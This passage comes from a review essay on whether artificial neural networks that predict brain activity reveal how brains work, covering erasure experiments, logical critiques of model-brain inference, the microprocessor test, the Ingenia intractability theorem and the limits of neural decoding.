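3. The correction that it passes back into the network has its sign flipped, so the network changes in whatever way makes the scans harder to predict.
4. The word predictor passes back an ordinary correction, which preserves the network's ability to model language.

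A control network went through the same procedure with the scans shuffled. Its scan predictor had no real relation to learn, so the flipped correction had nothing specific to erase. Merlin and Toneva compared the two networks only for participants whose match with the network had dropped significantly without a significant drop in language modelling performance. For BERT and *Harry Potter*, six of the eight participants met this condition.

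They then trained probes on both networks for more than 200 tasks, such as labelling parts of speech or working out which earlier word a pronoun refers to. The networks that matched the brain poorly did significantly worse overall. The losses were clearest on tasks involving syntax and meaning, but they varied between networks and texts.

| Network | Losses after training on *Harry Potter* | Losses after training on *The Moth Radio Hour* |
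|---|---|---|
| BERT | Significant in syntax, meaning, discourse, reasoning and morphology (the structure of words) | Significant in syntax and meaning |
| Llama | Significant in syntax and meaning | Significant in syntax and morphology |
| GPT-2 | Overall loss just short of significance (p = 0.055) | Inconsistent, because the erasure worked less well |

When Merlin and Toneva averaged over all six combinations, the loss in each separate area of language was not statistically significant.

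They conclude that a match with the brain is necessary for linguistic competence, but the experiment supports a narrower claim. The tasks measured what a probe could recover from the networks, and the networks' own predictions of held-out text had not become significantly worse. The brain's language regions presumably respond to syntax and meaning, so erasing whatever predicts those regions will also erase some information about syntax and meaning. The result is good evidence that the two systems have overlapping content, but it does not show that they process that content in the same way. A second control that erased an equal amount of information unrelated to the brain would help.

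Merlin and Toneva also tuned networks to match the scans better, and these outperformed the shuffled control in every setting. But the control, unlike the tuned networks, had been trained with the flipped correction, so part of the gap may reflect damage to the control. The original networks, before any of this training, are a fairer comparison, and the tuned networks outperformed them in most settings.

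### When a prediction becomes an explanation

In *From Prediction to Understanding*, Serre and Pavlick (2025) consider foundation models, which are large networks trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks. Their central claim is that a network's predictions, however accurate, explain nothing about the brain until someone has worked out how the network makes them. Otherwise, they warn, neuroscientists risk replacing one black box with another of similar complexity.

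Their historical example is Ptolemy, whose system of circles upon circles predicted the positions of the planets well but was wrong about how they move. Researchers recently found a similar problem in neural networks. They trained foundation models on simulated orbits that obeyed Newton's laws. The models predicted the orbits accurately but failed at related physics tasks, which suggests that they had not learned the laws. These conditions were favourable for learning the true mechanism, which was simple and had generated all the training data. The mechanisms that produce brain activity are far more complicated.

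Centaur is a network trained to predict people's choices in hundreds of psychology experiments. It outperforms classical cognitive models on people who were not in its training data, and training on human choices also made its internal activity match brain scans more closely. Yet critics found that it sometimes predicted choices accurately with no information about the task, by relying on regularities in the sequence of earlier choices. Its match with the brain therefore improved even though some of its accurate predictions came from a method that the participants could not have been using.

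Serre and Pavlick are more hopeful about what researchers can learn by studying the internal workings of networks. They describe experiments in which a language model receives the word "good". Adding one vector to the model's activity makes it produce "bad", and adding another makes it produce "bueno". The same vectors work in other contexts, so they infer that relations between concepts may correspond to consistent directions, and they propose looking for such directions in human brains.

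Researchers could test this for translation by recording the patterns that "good", "bueno" and "house" evoke in a bilingual patient. They would subtract the pattern for "good" from the pattern for "bueno", add the difference to the pattern for "house", and check whether the result is closer to the pattern for "casa" than to those for other words. The same test could not work for opposites, because if adding a vector v moved "good" to "bad", and adding v again moved it back to "good", then 2v would have to be zero. A vector that turns each word into its opposite must work differently, probably by setting off a computation in the network's later layers. A neuroscientist who looked for a fixed difference between the brain's patterns for opposites would therefore be looking for the wrong thing.

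Serre and Pavlick doubt that making networks larger will by itself produce the brain's mechanisms, because evolution and development shaped brains under constraints that networks do not face. They still think a mechanism found in a network is useful even if it differs from the brain's, because it gives experimenters a precise hypothesis to test.

### From a finding to a mechanism

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) discuss what it takes to establish a mechanism. They draw on the history of neuroscience to set out questions that apply to both brains and networks.

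The choice of measurement method affects every later conclusion. Researchers often test part of a network by replacing its activity with its activity on a different input, and the result can depend on how they altered the input and which score they use.

Researchers next choose whether to study single neurons, features, circuits or whole populations. Hu and colleagues want them to treat this choice as a hypothesis. A method can produce a striking picture at one level when the explanation lies at another. A search for specialised neurons, for example, would have missed the task information that Rigotti and colleagues found in the prefrontal population. In some image networks, however, changing single interpretable units alters the network's output.

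A system may contain information that plays no part in its behaviour, and Toneva's word-length experiment shows how easily containing information can be confused with using it. Disrupting the word-length information showed what the prediction of auditory cortex activity depended on, but not whether the language model itself relies on word length when it predicts text.

Even if a part matters to behaviour, its causal role may remain unclear. Briefly silencing a song area in a zebra finch disrupts the bird's singing at once, but if experimenters destroy the area permanently, the singing deteriorates and then recovers. The brief silencing disturbs other circuits downstream, so its effect is a poor guide to what the area does. Networks pose the opposite difficulty, because when researchers delete some of a language model's attention heads (the components that move information between words),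 later components partly make up for the loss, which makes the deleted heads look less important than they were. Hu and colleagues recommend stating in advance what operation a part performs and predicting which later quantities should change and which should not.

Organisation concerns how the parts depend on one another. While a mouse waits to make a planned movement, neurons on both sides of its frontal cortex show activity that predicts the movement. Each side might maintain the plan independently, or the two might need each other. When experimenters briefly silenced one side, its activity quickly returned to the pattern for the planned movement. When they silenced both sides, the activity had not recovered by the end of the waiting period. Hu and colleagues needed both results to infer that either side can hold the plan and restore it to the other.

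The last question about the system itself is what stays the same across conditions. In some language models, the algorithm for a task stays fairly constant during training and across model sizes, even though the components that carry it out change. The algorithm is then a better candidate for comparison with a brain than any particular component. Such findings can lead researchers to reconsider what they chose to study, so Hu and colleagues do not intend the questions as a checklist to complete in order.

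All of this establishes a mechanism only in the network. A network can solve a problem by different steps from those that produced its training data. Hu and colleagues therefore require independent evidence from the target system, such as a behavioural experiment, a new dataset or an intervention on the brain. Where possible, the test should not rely on the network.

### Stimuli on which models disagree

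In the Zuckerman Institute's *Why are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models* (2026), the neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte explains that when several networks predict human responses about equally well, more ordinary data may not help distinguish them. Nearly everyone, and every good network, recognises a neatly written 3. Kriegeskorte and other researchers therefore use AI methods to design images that one network classifies as a 3 and another as a 7. They show these "controversial" stimuli to people and see which network's answers are closer to the human answers.

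An example with invented numbers shows how much this can help. Suppose network A predicts that 99 per cent of people will answer "3" when shown a neat 3, and network B predicts 98 per cent. Each answer of "3" multiplies the odds in favour of A by 0.99/0.98, or about 1.01, so a hundred such answers multiply them by only about 2.8. If A predicts 90 per cent for an ambiguous image and B predicts 10 per cent, each answer of "3" multiplies the odds by 9, and three such answers multiply them by 729.

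The method can distinguish between theories as well as between individual networks. One theory is that people recognise digits by their features, such as the sharp angle, diagonal line and horizontal line of a 7. Another is that people use an internal model of how each digit is produced and judge which digit would best account for the image. Both theories make the same predictions about tidy handwriting, so researchers can only tell them apart using odd images. The same approach can be used to study animals and processes other than vision.

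However, the method only ranks the candidates that researchers choose to include, and the top-ranked one may still be wrong. Two networks could also give the same answers for every image the search produces but reach them by different steps.

### Networks that learn from brain recordings

In most of these studies, the networks learned a task, such as recognising objects or predicting words, and researchers then compared them with brains. Other networks are trained directly on brain recordings. A match between IT cortex and a network trained only to classify pictures is some evidence of what shaped IT cortex, but a match with a network trained to predict IT cortex is not, because predicting it was the goal. The second kind of network is useful as a stand-in for the brain, on which researchers can quickly test thousands of stimuli.

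The best-known example is a model of mouse visual cortex from 2025. Andreas Tolias of Stanford University and colleagues trained it on the brain activity of mice watching action films, as Weiler reports in *Building AI simulations of the human brain*. It predicts how neurons will respond to new kinds of images, and it also works for new animals. The Transmitter's *Why neural foundation models work* attributes this kind of generalisation to similar patterns of activity in animals doing the same thing, even though no two animals have the same neurons.

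Researchers can also use the mouse model's representation of a neuron to predict fairly well which visual area the neuron came from, and to distinguish up to 11 types of excitatory cell. Serre and Pavlick accept that these results partly agree with the anatomy, but point out that they do not reveal how the circuits compute anything.

*Predicting the brain is not understanding it* (Naveen A, 2026) reports that Meta's TRIBE v2 predicts the fMRI responses of 720 people to films, podcasts and text, and draws on more than 1,000 hours of recordings. It combines the two kinds of network. Existing networks for video, sound and language process the stimulus, and another network learns to predict the scans from their output. Some of its success may therefore come from features that the existing networks learned before they were connected to any brain data.

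Meta's *Introducing TRIBE v2* (2026) calls the model a "digital twin" of human neural activity and says that it will let researchers test theories without human subjects. The model could help them decide which experiments are worth running. But researchers still need to test their theories by scanning people, because when a theory fails on TRIBE v2, the model may be wrong rather than the theory, especially if the stimulus is unlike the films and podcasts used to train it.

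Even a network that stood in perfectly for the brain might not help anyone understand it. An essay on neural foundation models in The Transmitter contrasts such a network with the equations that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley devised for a neuron's electrical pulse. With four variables, the equations predicted the shape of the pulse and explained it by sodium rushing into the cell and potassium leaving more slowly. A network with a vast number of parameters could instead be exact but useless, like the map in a story by Jorge Luis Borges that is as large as the empire it depicts.

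### Brunton and Mineault

The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that several teams are betting tens of millions of dollars that such models will keep improving with more data. In November 2026 the neuroscientists Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault debated in *The Journal of Neuroscience* whether models that predict brain activity will also help explain it, and whether an explanation has to include the body.

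According to the Society for Neuroscience's *Featured Panel Sessions* (2026), Brunton argues that brains evolved to control bodies, which limits what we can learn by studying neural computation without a body. The Transmitter's *Breaking the jar* adds that neuroscientists often forget this when they study one part of the brain at a time. Mineault replies that foundation models are creating a data ecosystem in which prediction makes mechanisms easier to discover.

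The cell-type result supports Mineault's view, because a network that learned to predict activity also contained information about anatomy. But researchers needed a separate analysis to find that information, which is still far from a mechanism. Serre and Pavlick's condition also applies here, so researchers have to work out how the network makes its predictions before they can propose that the brain does the same.

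Brunton's objection is probably strongest where brain activity depends on what the animal is doing. In principle, a network could learn the effects of the body from enough data. According to the essay on neural foundation models, this probably won't work in practice, because the effects vary with attention, the state of the body and perhaps the animal's whole life history. Some projects already include part of this information. Stanford's *The Enigma Project*, also led by Tolias, trains networks of about a billion parameters on neural activity, visual input and the animal's behaviour together. These networks receive the behaviour as measurements, though, and do not control a body. Other researchers have begun to model the whole loop between brain, body and surroundings. If Brunton is right, those models should predict neural activity better than networks without a body when the animal behaves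 in ways that neither was trained on.

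## The view that matching representations say little about human cognition

Sceptics mostly accept the results described so far and agree that networks can predict brain activity, but they deny that this reveals much about how people see, speak or think. They mainly dispute the claim that brains and networks share a mechanism. Few want researchers to stop using networks.

### From prediction to mechanism

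Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, use formal logic to examine an inference that they find throughout the field:

1. If a network works like the brain, its activity will predict brain activity.
2. This network's activity predicts brain activity.
3. Therefore, this network works like the brain.

The conclusion does not follow, because the argument commits the fallacy of affirming the consequent. Similarly, rain makes the street wet, but a wet street does not prove that it has rained, since a burst pipe could also have wet it. Premise 1 supports only the inference that a network that fails to predict brain activity does not work like the brain.

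The argument becomes valid if we reverse premise 1 to "if a network predicts brain activity, then it works like the brain." But Guest and Martin doubt that anyone believes this. They point to adversarial images, which researchers alter too slightly for people to notice, but which can make a network label a panda a gibbon. If every network that predicted human responses to ordinary photographs worked like human vision, a network that made this mistake could not have predicted those responses, yet some networks that make it do predict them. Researchers usually conclude from such mistakes that the network needs different training or a better design. They don't count the mistakes as evidence against its resemblance to people, even though they count its successes as evidence for it.

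We can also repair the argument with a weaker premise, that a network would be unlikely to predict brain activity this well unless it worked like the brain. The conclusion is then only probable. Suppose we initially give a network a 10 per cent chance of working like the brain, and a 90 per cent chance of predicting the recordings well if it does. A good prediction raises the 10 per cent to only about 14 if networks that work differently also predict well 60 per cent of the time, but to about 67 if they do so just 5 per cent of the time.

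The strength of the evidence therefore depends on how often the wrong kind of network predicts well. This seems fairly common. The network that St-Yves and colleagues trained without a hierarchy accurately predicted activity in the visual areas, and Toneva's language models predicted activity in auditory cortex from word length. Guest and Martin also cite a deliberately absurd case in which the activity of neurons in a mouse's brain correlated with the price of a cryptocurrency.

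Guest and Martin acknowledge that inference to the best explanation, which scientists use all the time, has the same logical form as affirming the consequent. This makes the charge of fallacy less damaging than it first sounds. Their remaining objection is that such an inference works only when there are several good explanations to choose from, and they suspect that the field may not have any yet.

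Arguments from analogy need a similar kind of support. We can infer the melting point of every sample of a chemical element from one sample because elements are uniform. We can't do this with wax, because different waxes contain different substances. An inference from networks to brains likewise needs a reason why systems with similar activity should also share a mechanism. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis is one attempt to supply that reason, but it covers only the representations that systems reach, not the steps they take.

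Guest and Martin also want researchers to name the property of a network that is supposed to explain the brain. If the property is only that the network transforms its input nonlinearly, the brain surely has it too, but so do many other things.

### Two ways to add 47 and 38

Different mechanisms can carry out the same function, which philosophers call multiple realisability. A clockwork clock and a digital clock can show the same time on identical faces, but you learn nothing about the inside of one by opening the other. The same problem arises even in simple arithmetic.

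You can add 47 and 38 by carrying. You add 7 and 8 to get 15, write down the 5 and carry the 1, then add 4, 3 and 1 to get 8, so the answer is 85. You can also round 38 up to 40, add it to 47 to get 87, and take away the extra 2, which again gives 85. The two procedures agree on every other sum as well, so you can't tell from the answers alone which one a person used.

Looking at the intermediate states doesn't necessarily help. Suppose researchers record the digits that someone writes down when carrying, and use them to predict the intermediate total of someone who rounds (87 in the example). For pairs of numbers drawn at random from 10 to 99, a weighted sum of the digits explains about 99 per cent of the variation in that total, yet the person who carries never calculates that total. The prediction works because both 85 and 87 depend mostly on how large the original numbers were.

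The remaining 1 per cent contains the evidence about the procedure. Mistakes also help identify it, because someone who forgets to carry will answer 75, while someone who forgets to take away the 2 will answer 87. Mechanisms can therefore be discovered despite multiple realisability, but we may learn very little about them from a high overall score.

A single behaviour can have very many possible explanations. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, give the example of sorting a list, for which computer scientists have many procedures. A computer, a system of water pipes or a group of people can carry out any of them. If there are a hundred candidate procedures and ten ways to build each, a theorist has a thousand possible explanations for the same behaviour, but psychologists usually compare only a handful.

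### Experiments that vary one thing at a time

In *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision* (2023), Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues make a similar argument about vision. They dispute three kinds of evidence that networks are the best models of human vision: networks classify photographs more accurately than other models, better predict which photographs people will get wrong, and better predict brain activity.

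Many features vary together in ordinary photographs. A picture of an elephant usually contains an elephant's outline, grey wrinkled skin and dry grass. A network that relies on the skin and a person who relies on the outline will both answer "elephant". Bowers and colleagues would rather judge networks by psychological experiments that change one feature and hold the others fixed. They report that networks have failed to reproduce most of the findings from such experiments.

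The best-known failure concerns texture. Geirhos and colleagues (2019) made images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. When people chose either the shape or the texture, they chose the shape about 96 per cent of the time, compared with about 22 per cent for the image classifier ResNet-50. Newer networks are much closer to people. In 2023, Google's ViT-22B, which has 22 billion parameters, chose the shape 87 per cent of the time.

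Networks can also fail to register how the parts of an object fit together. Baker and Elder (2022) cut silhouettes of animals in two, flipped one half to face the other way and rejoined them. This left most of the local detail intact but disrupted the overall shape. People found the altered animals harder to recognise, but the change hardly affected the networks, including some that the researchers had modified to be more like the brain. There has been progress here too. Doshi and colleagues (2025) tested 86 networks on pairs of images that depict different objects using the same pieces in different arrangements. Scores varied widely, and the best came from recent networks such as DINOv2, which learned from images without labels.

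These results weaken the claim that networks can't see shape as people do, but they support the argument for controlled experiments. Benchmarks of ordinary photographs had not revealed either failure, and researchers could measure the later improvement only because someone had designed an experiment that separated the factors.

### Replies to Bowers and colleagues

The journal printed the article with a large set of commentaries. A group that included Martin Schrimpf, who works on benchmarks for comparing networks with brains, objected that Bowers and colleagues had rejected the leading models without offering alternatives, and had avoided the public platforms on which researchers compare models. The objection is reasonable if the question is which model to use today, but the best available model can still work quite differently from human vision.

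Golan, Taylor and colleagues (2023) reply in *Deep neural networks are not a single hypothesis but a language* that researchers can use networks to state many different hypotheses. If they are right, ResNet-50's failures count against ResNet-50, not networks in general. The improvement in shape recognition supports their view. But by the same reasoning, when one network predicts the brain well, the result supports only the hypothesis that network expresses, and researchers still have to work out what that hypothesis is.

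Some of the other commentators largely accepted the criticism. Linsley and Serre (2023), in *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data*, argue that the gap between human and network strategies has been widening as networks become larger and more accurate. This is hard to reconcile with the results on texture, so the trend probably depends on which aspect of vision researchers measure. Summerfield and Thompson (2023), in *Thinking beyond the ventral stream*, agree that networks often miss known constraints on perception. They would keep deep learning but use tasks closer to those that vision evolved for, such as understanding a scene or preparing a skilled movement.

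Bowers and colleagues replied that they had never proposed abandoning networks. They also rejected the idea that a serious model of vision must be image-computable, meaning that it can take any image as input and produce a response. They argued that models should aim to explain rather than predict. For example, a theory of why people group nearby dots together could be right even if nobody could run it on a photograph of a street.

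*Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science* (2025) presents the opposite case. It reviews evidence that people behave differently in natural settings and that such settings engage brain systems differently, so a theory built on simple laboratory displays may fail outside the laboratory. This is a good reason to test models in both settings, but failing the simple experiments still counts against a model, because people can do those too.

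### A microprocessor as a test animal

Sceptics also doubt the tools used to study brains. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) tested those tools on a system that engineers already understand completely, a simulation of the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. The simulation was built from microscope images of the real chip, and Jonas and Kording could record or disable any of its 3,510 transistors. The processor's "behaviours" were three video games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*.

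An engineer would explain the chip as a hierarchy. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and carries it out using registers, which hold numbers, and an arithmetic unit, which combines them. The arithmetic unit contains adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether standard methods would lead to this explanation.

| Method | What it found | What it missed |
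|---|---|---|
| Grouping transistors by their connections | Several apparent types | The chip has only one physical type |
| Disabling one transistor at a time | 186 transistors that were each essential to just one game | They perform general operations, such as addition |
| Measuring what each transistor responds to | A few transistors with strong tuning to the brightness of the latest pixel | The examples had no direct role in setting the brightness |
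| Averaging activity over a region | Rhythms that looked like those of a brain | The rhythms were by-products of the computation |
| Testing whether past activity in one region helps predict another (Granger causality) | Registers influence the accumulator, which holds results | In *Pitfall*, it missed the influence in the other direction |
| Reducing all the activity to six components | Components that tracked the clock and the signal for reading or writing memory | How the processor uses these signals to compute |

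The experiment with disabled transistors is the easiest to misread. Jonas and Kording forced each transistor permanently on and checked whether each of three games still drew its first frame. All three games failed for 1,560 of the transistors, two failed for another 200, and only one failed for 186. A transistor essential only to *Donkey Kong* supports an operation that the other two games did not need while starting up, but a researcher who knew nothing about computers might conclude that it was specific to *Donkey Kong*.

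The last row is the most relevant to decoding. The components matched signals that the chip really uses, but Jonas and Kording still learned little about how it processes information. They suggest that simpler tasks would have helped. If the chip had performed the same calculation at every step, the effects of disabling a transistor would have been much easier to interpret. Bowers and colleagues ask for the same kind of control in experiments on vision.

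The obvious reply is that a processor is a poor stand-in for a brain. People designed it, while brains evolved and learn. It also tolerates damage much less well. Losing any one of those 1,560 transistors stopped every game, whereas most animals can lose a single neuron without visible effect. As Stanford University's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* points out, nobody knows whether the brain has a hierarchy of modules like the processor's, so a method that misses such a hierarchy may not be missing anything in a brain.

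In a learned distributed representation, similar things usually have similar patterns, as in Hinton and colleagues' example of chimpanzees and gorillas. This is not always true of the binary numbers in a processor. It stores 127 as 01111111 and 128 as 10000000, which differ in all eight digits, while 127 and 255 (11111111) differ in only one. A method that compares distances between patterns could therefore find meaningful structure in a brain and nothing useful in this chip.

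Jonas and Kording warn against generalising from processors to brains, but they note that brains also have modules that change what they respond to, and rhythms that may serve as clocks. They see little reason to expect the methods they tested on a processor to be more meaningful on brains. That conclusion seems too strong for methods that depend on distances between patterns. But their result shows that these methods can produce tidy, publishable findings about a system while revealing almost nothing about how it works, and researchers studying a brain have no known design to check their findings against. A trained network would be a fairer test than a processor, because it has learned its representations and researchers can still check their conclusions by changing any part of it.

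### Decoys and the Ingenia theorem

Van Rooij and colleagues make the most sweeping case. They accept that thinking may be a form of computation, but reject what they call makeism, the belief that we can explain the mind by building one. They argue that any AI system built in the next few decades will be a decoy that may look like a mind, and that treating it as a model of human thinking will distort our understanding of people.

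They support this with a theorem about an imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has perfect data on what people do in different situations and can use any learning method, present or future. Her task is to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, that behaves a little more like a person than chance would allow:

Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n)

Here s is a situation, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and Bₛ is the set of behaviours that people might show in s. If B contains 1,000 behaviours and people might show 10 of them in a given situation, chance is 1 per cent, and A has to beat that by the small margin ε(n), where n measures how complex the situations are. Dr Ingenia only needs a non-negligible probability of success.

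Van Rooij and colleagues argue that the task is still intractable, meaning that the resources it needs grow astronomically as situations become more complex. Their proof works by contradiction:

1. Suppose a fast learning method could solve Dr Ingenia's problem.
2. Take a different problem, in which someone supplies labelled examples and promises that either a short, efficient program predicts every label, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The task is to say which is true.
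3. Run the learning method on these examples several times, and test the best resulting program on new ones.
4. If it clearly beats chance, a perfect program must exist. If it doesn't, there is none.
5. The learning method would therefore solve the labelling problem quickly. But an earlier theorem by Shuichi Hirahara shows that this problem is intractable, so no such learning method can exist.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, locates the error in step 3. The learning method was supposed to work on human behaviour, but the proof applies it to examples that could come from almost any source. Human behaviour is highly structured. A record of people's chess moves, for instance, follows the rules of chess. A method could exploit such structure and still fail on examples produced by a cryptographic code, whose output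 is designed to look random.

Guerzhoy shows that the argument would also rule out things networks can already do. If we replace "human behaviour" with "the labels of photographs in ImageNet", a standard collection of images, the same steps lead to the conclusion that no network can feasibly learn to classify those photographs, which networks have done since 2012. The argument would even rule out learning to tell dark images from bright ones. Intractability is a claim about the hardest cases of a problem, so a particular case can still be easy. For example, large sudoku grids are intractable in general, but anyone can complete one with a single empty square.

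This objection seems to defeat the proof as published. Guerzhoy claims only that van Rooij and colleagues haven't shown learning human behaviour to be intractable, and doesn't claim to have shown that it is tractable. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026), which sorts sceptical arguments by the kind of computational limit they invoke, also uses the proof as an example of how stating an argument formally can expose a flaw in it.

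Without the theorem, some of the other claims lose their support. Van Rooij and colleagues say that anyone who finds an AI system very human-like has not tested it critically enough. That would be a fair inference if the theorem held. If it doesn't, they are dismissing any favourable result in advance, and researchers have to examine each system to see how human-like it is.

The objection to makeism still stands, because it can rest on multiple realisability. Even a system that behaved exactly like a person might do so by different steps, so building it would not by itself explain how people think. In a 2026 article summarised by Radboud University, Van Rooij and Guest compared AI models to tide tables, which predict the tides without explaining them.

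Van Rooij and colleagues approve of using simulations to show whether a proposed mechanism could produce a certain behaviour, provided that nobody takes the result as proof of what the brain does. Hu and colleagues take a similar position, treating a mechanism found in a network as only a hypothesis about the brain. The two groups differ mainly over whether large trained networks are a good place to look for such hypotheses, and the flawed theorem is no reason to think that they aren't.

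## Whether a decoder finds what the system itself uses

A decoder may recover information that the system doesn't use. Even if the system does use it, the features that researchers decode may not be the ones around which the system organises its activity. For example, a network could use danger and size only in combinations that nobody has thought to decode.

### The decoder's dictum

In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) criticise what they call the decoder's dictum, the claim that if researchers can decode information from a pattern of neural activity, they have strong evidence that the pattern represents it. Like Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen, they hold that activity represents information only if the system uses that information. They argue that the dictum is false because decoding is poor evidence of such use.

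Defenders of the dictum say that a linear decoder is simple enough that a single neuron could plausibly do what it does. They argue that if a linear decoder recovers a feature, the feature is already in a form that the brain can use, and the decoder can stand in for the neurons that receive the signal. Neuroscientists don't treat the success of a flexible nonlinear decoder as a guide to what the brain represents, because such a decoder could recover almost anything from visual cortex, including features that no later neuron could extract.

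Ritchie and colleagues argue that linear decoders are greedy, because they pick up any difference between the patterns, whether or not the brain uses it. Their main example is the primary visual cortex, or V1, where visual signals first reach the cortex. Neurons in V1 respond to edges at particular orientations, and neurons with similar preferences sit together in narrow columns. A decoder can identify from a brain scan which orientation a person is looking at. But a typical voxel is too coarse to separate the columns, so the decoder must be using something else, which might be small accidents in how the voxels sample the columns, a large-scale bias in V1's map of the visual field, or activity caused by the edges of the stimulus. Although V1 does represent orientation, nobody can say whether the decoder uses the same signal as the brain.

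Comparing the accuracy of decoders across regions doesn't settle whether the brain uses what they find. Most neurons in V5, an area specialised for motion, respond selectively to the direction of motion, whereas fewer than half of those in V1 do. Yet in an experiment that Ritchie and colleagues describe, a decoder was 86 per cent accurate in V1 and 65 per cent in V5. Later work traced the higher accuracy in V1 to a bias in its response to direction that V5 does not have.

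Failure to decode information is also unreliable evidence that the information is absent. Another team tried to decode the identity of faces from scans of the macaque's face patches, regions full of neurons that respond to faces. They failed in the patches nearest the front of the brain, although recordings from single neurons show that those patches represent identity strongly.

To show that careful scientists believe the dictum, Ritchie and colleagues cite six published examples, including reviews by people who helped develop the methods. They compare decoding brain scans to research on brain-controlled cursors, where an engineer needs a signal that moves the cursor reliably, whether or not the brain uses that signal. In their view, neuroscientists who decode scans usually know no more than the engineer about what the brain itself uses.

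### A feature that is easy to decode and does nothing

Suppose the three-unit network controls a robot, and one output sets how far the robot backs away from an animal. The output is (2 × unit 1 + unit 2 + unit 3)/6, which equals the animal's danger. For an animal with danger 3 and size 1, the state is (5, 4, 4) and the output is 3.

Adding 2s, which is (−2, 2, 2), changes the state to (3, 6, 6). The size decoder now gives (−3 + 6 + 6)/3 = 3 instead of 1, but the output is (6 + 6 + 6)/6 = 3, the same as before. Changing the size encoded in the state therefore has no effect on what the robot does, even though size can be decoded perfectly.

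A decoded property can correlate with behaviour even if the system does not use it. If most of the large animals in a test are dangerous, the decoded size will predict how far the robot backs away, though the robot may be responding only to danger. To find out whether size plays a part, researchers would have to include small dangerous animals such as scorpions and large harmless ones such as cows, or change the size on its own.

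Whether a system uses some information also depends on which behaviour we ask about. If the robot had a second output for whether an animal would fit through a door, the network would then need information about the animal's size.

### Which decodable information predicts behaviour

Neuroscientists usually can't change just one feature in a human brain, so they often look for a link between decoding and performance instead. In a 2007 experiment that Ritchie and colleagues describe, people in a scanner judged the category of shapes, and the experimenters decoded the category from their brain activity. Decoding from the early visual areas worked whether or not the person answered correctly, but decoding from the lateral occipital cortex, a region involved in recognising objects, worked only on correct trials. This suggests that people's answers depended on the information in the lateral occipital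 cortex, and that the information in the early areas was not enough to produce a correct answer.

Reaction times allow a more demanding test. A linear decoder draws a boundary between two categories of activity patterns. If people decide in a similar way, they should find cases near the boundary harder and respond to them more slowly. For example, if the robot's designers divide animals into safe and dangerous at danger 2, an animal with danger 2.1 is a close call and one with danger 5 is easy. Two studies of human vision, one using fMRI and the other using magnetic recordings, found that people did respond faster to objects whose patterns lay further from the boundary.

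In *Finding decodable information that can be read out in behaviour*, Grootswagers, Cichy and Carlson (2018) used a decoder to map where in the brain they could recover an object's category, then tested where the same decoder also predicted how people categorised the objects. Category was decodable across broad parts of the visual system, but only some of those representations predicted behaviour. Hu and colleagues cite this result as a clear case of the difference between available and used information.

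Ritchie and colleagues prefer tests of this kind because a theory of how people make decisions connects the brain activity to the behaviour, but they don't regard the existing results as sufficient. For example, activity in V1 can predict whether someone sees a visual illusion, although V1 mainly represents simple features such as orientation. Its activity affects later stages, and those stages may determine what the person reports. A region can also contain information that the brain has to transform before using, and that information will still correlate with behaviour.

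### Removing information from a network

With networks, researchers can go beyond correlations by controlling the training data. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2021), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using data in which a property such as tense did not help with the task. Probes still recovered the property from the networks' activity. Much of the information came from the ready-made word vectors that the networks received as input, so finding it was weak evidence that the task required it.

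In *Amnesic Probing* (2021), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues found the directions in the language model BERT's internal representations from which a linear probe could recover a property such as part of speech. They erased those directions and measured how much worse BERT became at predicting words. The probe's accuracy was a poor guide to how much BERT depended on the property.

In the three-unit network, we can erase size from (5, 4, 4) by subtracting s, which leaves (6, 3, 3). A decoder now gives danger 3 and size 0, and the robot backs away as far as before. If we instead erase danger by subtracting 3d from the original (5, 4, 4), we get (−1, 1, 1), and the output drops to 0. A probe would have scored 100 per cent on both features before either erasure, but the robot's output depended only on danger.

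Erasure can mislead as well. Suppose "striped" lies along (1, 0, 0), as in the earlier example of crowding. Erasing that direction sets unit 1 to zero and gives (0, 4, 4), so the output falls from 3 to 1.33. A researcher might conclude that the robot relies heavily on stripes, when the damage came from the overlap between the directions for stripes and danger. Elazar and colleagues also erased the same number of random directions. This shows whether the original erasure did more damage than a random one would, but it can't rule out an overlap like this one.

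Five years later, Hu and colleagues recommend such tests as standard practice. Merlin and Toneva have applied erasure, previously used on grammatical categories, to a language model's match with the brain.

### Important features that barely show

Decoding can make an unused feature look important, and other common methods can make an important feature look negligible. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network trained to answer two yes-or-no questions about a list of binary inputs. The easy question could be answered with a weighted sum of the inputs, while the other required a highly nonlinear combination. The network learned to answer both perfectly on new inputs.

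Lampinen and colleagues looked at the layer just before the answers, after which the network needs only a weighted sum and a threshold to answer either question. The easy feature accounted for more than 50 per cent of the variance there, and the hard feature for about 5 per cent. Even units that carried information about the hard feature tended to respond more strongly to the easy one.

Variance is a poor measure of importance because a later unit can compensate for a weak signal with a large weight. If danger and size vary equally and independently in the three-unit network, danger accounts for two thirds of the variance, since the squared lengths of d and s are 6 and 3. If the network stored size along s/10 instead of s, size would account for only about 0.5 per cent of the variance (0.03 out of 6.03), but a later unit with weights ten times larger would recover it exactly. An experimenter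 working with noisy recordings from a brain would probably miss such a weak size signal.

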